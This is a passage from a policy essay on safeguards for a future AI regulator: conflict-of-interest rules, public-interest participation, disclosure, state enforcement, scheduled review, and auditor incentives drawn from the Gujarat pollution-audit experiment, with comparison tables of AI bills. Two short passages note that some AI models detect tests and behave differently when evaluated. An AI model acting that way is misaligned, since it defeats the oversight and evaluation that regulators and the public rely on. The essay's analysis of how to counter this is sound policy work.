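The ICC's ban on owning railroad shares was in force both when the agency refused the railroads higher rates and when it protected them, so the ban cannot explain the change. A similar ban for AI officials would still remove an obvious conflict of interest, with few drawbacks. Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before taking a job in the industry, are harder to judge, because patent examiners favoured their future employers while lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission seem mostly to have become tougher. That suggests a long wait for officials who decide whether a particular developer may release a model, and a shorter one for researchers who design tests. A long wait for everyone could leave the agency without the specialists it needs.

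### Giving outsiders a seat

Officials and companies that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, with companies reporting problems early and officials not punishing every honest mistake. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1991) points out that the same familiarity also encourages capture and corruption. The usual precautions are to rotate staff, limit their discretion and give one agency several industries to oversee, but these also make cooperation harder. The paper proposes keeping the close relationship and adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see what the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and be able to go to court if the regulator failed to act.

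They also concluded that some forms of capture are desirable, partly because they use the word more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. For example, an inspector who overlooks a late form because the company has just reported a serious fault helps the company and probably the public.

A public-interest group can be captured too. A developer could fund it, hire its staff or persuade its leaders that a weak rule was the best available. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take such subtle influences seriously enough, and doubts that their reforms would make regulation serve the public better. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that a group too friendly with the industry could lose its seat to a competing group. That works only if several capable groups exist, as they do in AI. Twenty organisations, from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies,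 signed ARI's September letter to the Senate. But few of them could assess a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and the agency could not show such results to just anyone. Congress would have to pay for some technical staff and security clearances.

In the older agencies, it mattered a great deal who had the right to take part. Established truckers could appear at a newcomer's hearing, and used this right to keep competitors out. Farmers whose herds were free of disease wanted strict controls, and their support helped the Bureau of Animal Industry. An AI law could give a formal role to hospitals, banks and consumer groups, which an unsafe model would harm. It could also let rival developers submit technical evidence but not argue that the market is full.

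### Public records, states and scheduled review

An agency can publish records at little expense, but the effects depend on what the records contain. The railroads' public price lists exposed secret discounts but also made collusion easier. An AI agency should therefore publish its standards, test results and reasons for decisions, but not developers' prices or release plans.

Disclosure may also become less useful as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to voluntary commitments by leading developers. A court can understand a secret sentencing formula once the company reveals it. But some recent AI models detect tests and change their behaviour, so publishing the test results doesn't show how they behave when they aren't being tested. Rost rated the FDA's oversight of medical devices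 that use AI strong on accountability, because the FDA reviews evidence before sale, holds public advisory meetings and can withdraw a product. These are one analyst's ratings of six cases, and Rost warns that the comparison can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

State enforcement provides a backup if the federal regulator is weak, and mortgage borrowers suffered when they lost that protection before the 2008 crisis. The July FRONTIER Act would preserve part of it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue developers that broke the federal reporting and audit rules. The bill bars states from adding duties in those areas, so a state could enforce the federal rules when federal officials failed to, but could not strengthen them.

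Steamboat regulation provides a counterargument. A 2026 law review note on SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, examines three federal steamboat laws. The 1838 law told local judges to appoint inspectors and required boats to carry "suitable" safety equipment, without defining "suitable". People who understood boilers often had a financial interest in making them, so judges struggled to find qualified inspectors, and standards varied by place. In 1852 Congress specified boiler materials and pressure tests and required engineers and pilots to hold licences, but it left inspection to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi while overloaded and running with a badly repaired boiler, killing more than 1,700 people. The 1871 law created a national inspection service with uniform qualifications for its staff.

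The note concludes that an AI law needs precise rules, a central body with technical expertise, and control over both how developers build models and how people use them. It draws a different warning from the meat law, whose compliance costs fell hardest on small packers. It also raises the concern that SB 1047's board would have given the industry too much influence. The steamboat history supports central standards and qualified inspectors better than it supports excluding the states. The *Sultana* sailed in breach of a federal law that local officials enforced badly, and a second enforcer with its own powers might have stopped it. Congress can set a national minimum and still let states enforce it.

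None of the early regulatory laws required Congress to review the whole statute after a set period, so there is little direct evidence about this feature. The trucking controls lasted from 1935 to 1980, long after the Depression ended, which suggests that a deadline might have helped. But regular renewal of the FDA's fees gives drug companies a chance to bargain every five years. An AI law could require a review without making the agency's powers or funding expire if Congress failed to act.

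Someone would also need to look for capture in the years between. In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) doubts that Congress will often redesign an agency that an industry has already captured. He proposes an executive branch body to investigate and document capture, and suggests that its recommendations should take effect unless Congress objects. After *Slaughter*, a president who had helped the industry could dismiss that body's leaders too. Congress's auditors are a safer choice, and the July FRONTIER Act already requires them to report yearly on whether the private verifiers remain independent.

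### When companies choose their own auditors

Several AI bills rely on private bodies to check developers. The best evidence on whether such bodies report honestly comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, because researchers there randomly varied the auditors' incentives.

From 1996, Gujarat required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state could remove auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper testing at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

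Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned 233 of them at random to the new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.
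3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the study, the researchers secretly checked a sample of those plants too. Auditors had reported that 93% of them met the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 56% of the independent readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings.

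Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants where someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them, so the change came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the new system. Average pollution from the factories fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Plants had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or power to about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

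Some auditors still misreported under the new system. In the final checks, 39% of auditors' smoke readings at the plants under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of independent readings. Duflo and colleagues also introduced most of the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the other three parts. They expect the parts to depend on each other. A plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor whose fee didn't cover the tests would have to skip some of them.

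### What Gujarat suggests for AI verifiers

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay its IVO and could presumably replace it, which is the bill's most important similarity to the old Gujarat system. The bill's main safeguards are a licence that the government can revoke and a requirement that IVOs be independent, but Gujarat had similar rules on paper. An IVO could depend more heavily on each client than a Gujarat auditor did, because only a handful of developers would have to hire one. If four IVOs shared five clients, losing one client could cost an IVO half or all of its income.

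Trahan's November version would have the government assign the evaluators. To match the arrangement that worked in Gujarat more closely, the law would also need a central fund, fees high enough to pay for thorough testing, and government staff to repeat some tests without warning. The MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, so the same questions apply to it. Random assignment would offer less protection in AI than it did in Gujarat, because there are so few evaluators that a developer could try to win over all of them.

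AI is also harder to measure than smoke. Engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but the July bill's test is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts can disagree about that. Repeat checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of network. The government would have to test the same version of the model under the same conditions and watch for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers would also need a reason to act on a bad report, which the November bill provides by letting officials order corrections before a catastrophe is imminent.

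#### The case for licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the fullest argument for private oversight. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical ability to write detailed AI rules, while industry-written standards leave public choices to people whom voters can't remove. Under their plan, the government would set the required results and license several private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to hire one. A government might, for example, require high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make biological weapons. A panel of experts would then decide which testing firms were good enough to give that assurance.

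Companies could switch between private regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and convenience. A regulator that failed to achieve the result set by the government would lose its licence, which is supposed to keep them from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark think competition would attract investors and engineers to the work of testing AI, which they doubt a government agency could do. The government's job would also be easier, since it would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

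That last advantage largely disappears for frontier models, where the government might have as many verifiers to supervise as developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with two or three developers could not support real competition between regulators. They also warn that governments may neglect their own oversight role. Before the 2008 financial crisis, no government body formally oversaw the agencies that rated risky securities. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the federal aviation regulator spent far too little supervising the company.

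The Gujarat results count against letting companies choose who checks them, but they don't refute Hadfield and Clark. Under the old system in Gujarat, the regulator barely read the audits, whereas Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on a government that checks results closely and revokes licences. No plants in the experiment had both a free choice of auditor and strict government checking. Strict checking might be enough to make company choice work, but a government able to do it well would already have much of the expertise that private regulators are meant to supply.

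How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of paying them. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, while a "vigilant incentive", the paper's term, pays it unless the government discovers it missed something it should have caught.

Suppose careful testing costs a regulator $1 million more per developer than it can recover in fees, and the government offers $2 million. With a bounty, developers soon learn which regulators test carefully and behave safely under them. Those regulators then catch no violations, earn no bounty, lose $1 million on each developer and stop testing carefully. With the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator collects the $2 million and nets $1 million, while a careless one loses the payment whenever the government finds a fault it missed.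 Gujarat's bonus worked similarly because it rewarded accurate readings, not the number of violations. Bova and colleagues assume the government can find faults a regulator missed, so their system also requires capable public testers.

### The features side by side

In the historical table, "not specified" means the law did not address the point, and it means the same for the July FRONTIER Act. For the other AI proposals, it means the outlines and press accounts leave the point open.

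| Feature | ICC, 1887–1920 | ICC, 1920–80 | Meat law, 1906 | Food and drug law, 1906 | Vaccine licences, 1902 | Drug approval, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mandate without power over prices or market need | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No duty to promote the industry | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Funding that firms cannot withdraw | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often too small | Yes | Yes | Until 1992 |
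| Own inspectors and data | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; companies run the trials |
| Burden of proof on the firm | From 1910, for rate increases | Yes, but on new truckers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff with a professional reputation | Few experts | Few experts at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders' right to take part | Shippers could complain | Shippers and rival truckers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Limited |
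| Public records | Rates | Rates | Mark on the meat | Court judgments | Licence number on the label | Partly |
| Ban on owning shares in regulated firms | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| State enforcement | Within each state | Limited | Within each state | Alongside federal law | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scheduled review | No | No | No | No | No | Fees only, from 1992 |
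| Treatment of the industry | Weak, then strict on rates | Protected established truckers | Strict on disease, weak on labels | Helped honest food firms, failed against false cures | Cleaner vaccines, fewer producers | Stronger proof, heavy burden on small firms |

| Feature | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
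| Safety mandate without power over prices or market need | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can limit growth in capabilities |
| Department with no duty to promote AI sales | Mostly (Energy) | No (Commerce) | No (Commerce) | No (Commerce) | No (Commerce) |
| Funding that firms cannot withdraw | Department's budget | Limited fees only | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Government's own testers | Yes | No | Not specified | No; relies on IVOs | Yes |
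| Burden of proof on the developer | Must take part, but no pass mark | Largest must satisfy an IVO | Not specified | Yes | Must meet federal standards |
| Who chooses the private auditor | No private auditor | Developer | Government | Not specified | Not specified |
| Protection for professional staff | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Outsiders' right to take part | Not specified | Comments on proposed rules | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
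| Public records | Not specified | Registry, model reports and redacted audits | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Limits on financial ties and later jobs | Not specified | Independence rule for IVOs only | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Role of the states | Existing laws stay | Can enforce federal rules, but not add duties in the same areas | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |
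| Scheduled review | Plan for permanent oversight goes to Congress | Yearly report on IVOs; thresholds every two years | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
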